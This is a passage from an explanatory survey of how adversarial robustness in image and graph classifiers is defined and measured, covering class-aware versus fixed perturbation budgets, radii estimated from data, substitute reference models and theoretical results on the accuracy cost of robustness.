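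The researchers also found that the usual measure ranked the models in the same order as the class-aware one when the attack was strong enough, but the order could change considerably under weak attacks. This supports using the usual measure to compare models, as long as the attack finds most models' faults before the class changes.

On Cora-ML, a real network of scientific papers, nodes with one edge typically kept their predicted class after more than ten edge changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness but cannot measure it, because nobody knows the process that generated the network.

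Even in the artificial graphs, the reference gives a node's most likely class, which may differ from the class drawn for it at random. An attacker who adds edges changes the evidence about the node's class but not the class itself. If a fraudulent account makes honest friends, a classifier that still calls it fraudulent is right.

### Doing without the true class

Except on artificial data, each of these definitions requires information about the true class of images outside the data set. The oracle-based formulas require the true class of each perturbed image, SCORE requires its class probabilities, and the regions and directions require the location of the class boundary. Perceptual distances require this information indirectly, since Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance perfectly aligned with human judgement is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

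#### Estimating from samples

Chowdhury and Urner estimate the radius from the data. For each image, they find the distance ρ to the nearest image with another label and set the radius to c·ρ, where c is a constant. If c is at most ½, the balls around images of different classes never overlap. They add random points from each ball to the training data and prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the enlarged set still approaches perfect accuracy as the data grow, provided that every input has a definite class. Their experiments use artificial data sets.

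Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri similarly prove that some simple methods approach the classifier they define as ideal, given enough data. One is k-nearest neighbors, which classifies by a vote of the k nearest examples, but k must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of examples. A smaller k can be enough for accuracy but not for a correct answer throughout each region.

Both results rely on the distance between data points, so they share the weakness of budgets based on class separation. In the two-pixel data set, c = ½ gives the near image a radius of 0.25, more than twice the distance at which its label changes. On MNIST, c = ½ would give every digit an L∞ radius of at least 0.368, although people relabelled some altered digits at 0.3. A smaller c would help, but only human labels could show how small it must be.

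Suggala and colleagues suggest using a strong pre-trained model in place of the reference classifier. This makes the formulas computable, but the substitute's mistakes then count as correct. If the substitute had the same boundary as the late classifier, the formulas would show no errors in the late classifier.

#### Keeping a small fixed budget

The other reply is to keep the radius fixed but make it small. Chowdhury and Urner give an argument for this, although they favour adaptive radii. Suppose that at most a share s of the data lies within a radius r of a point where an ideal classifier changes its answer. They prove that the ordinary error rate of the most robust classifier at radius r is then at most s higher than that of the most accurate classifier. For example, if 3% of images can change class within the budget, choosing the most robust classifier lowers accuracy by at most 3 percentage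 points.

The theorem does not limit errors between the data points, where the late classifier goes wrong. In one constructed case, a radius slightly above the safe one makes the most accurate and the most robust classifiers disagree on half of the data, so a fixed budget needs a safety margin.

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) offers some theoretical support for the fixed radius. It studies the two-class classifiers with the lowest possible robust error. In many of its examples, their boundary lies near that of the most accurate classifier. Classifiers that tie for the lowest robust error can differ in ordinary accuracy, so choosing carefully among them could reduce the loss of accuracy. However, the examples use known distributions and don't show where a trained network's boundary lies.

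Researchers have mostly kept the convention. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out an ambiguity in it. If two neighbouring inputs get different answers, either could be called an adversarial version of the other. The paper still builds on the standard definition.

The convention makes checks quick and scores comparable even if the radius is not exactly right for every image. But the scores are a sound measure of robustness only if few images change their true class within that radius.
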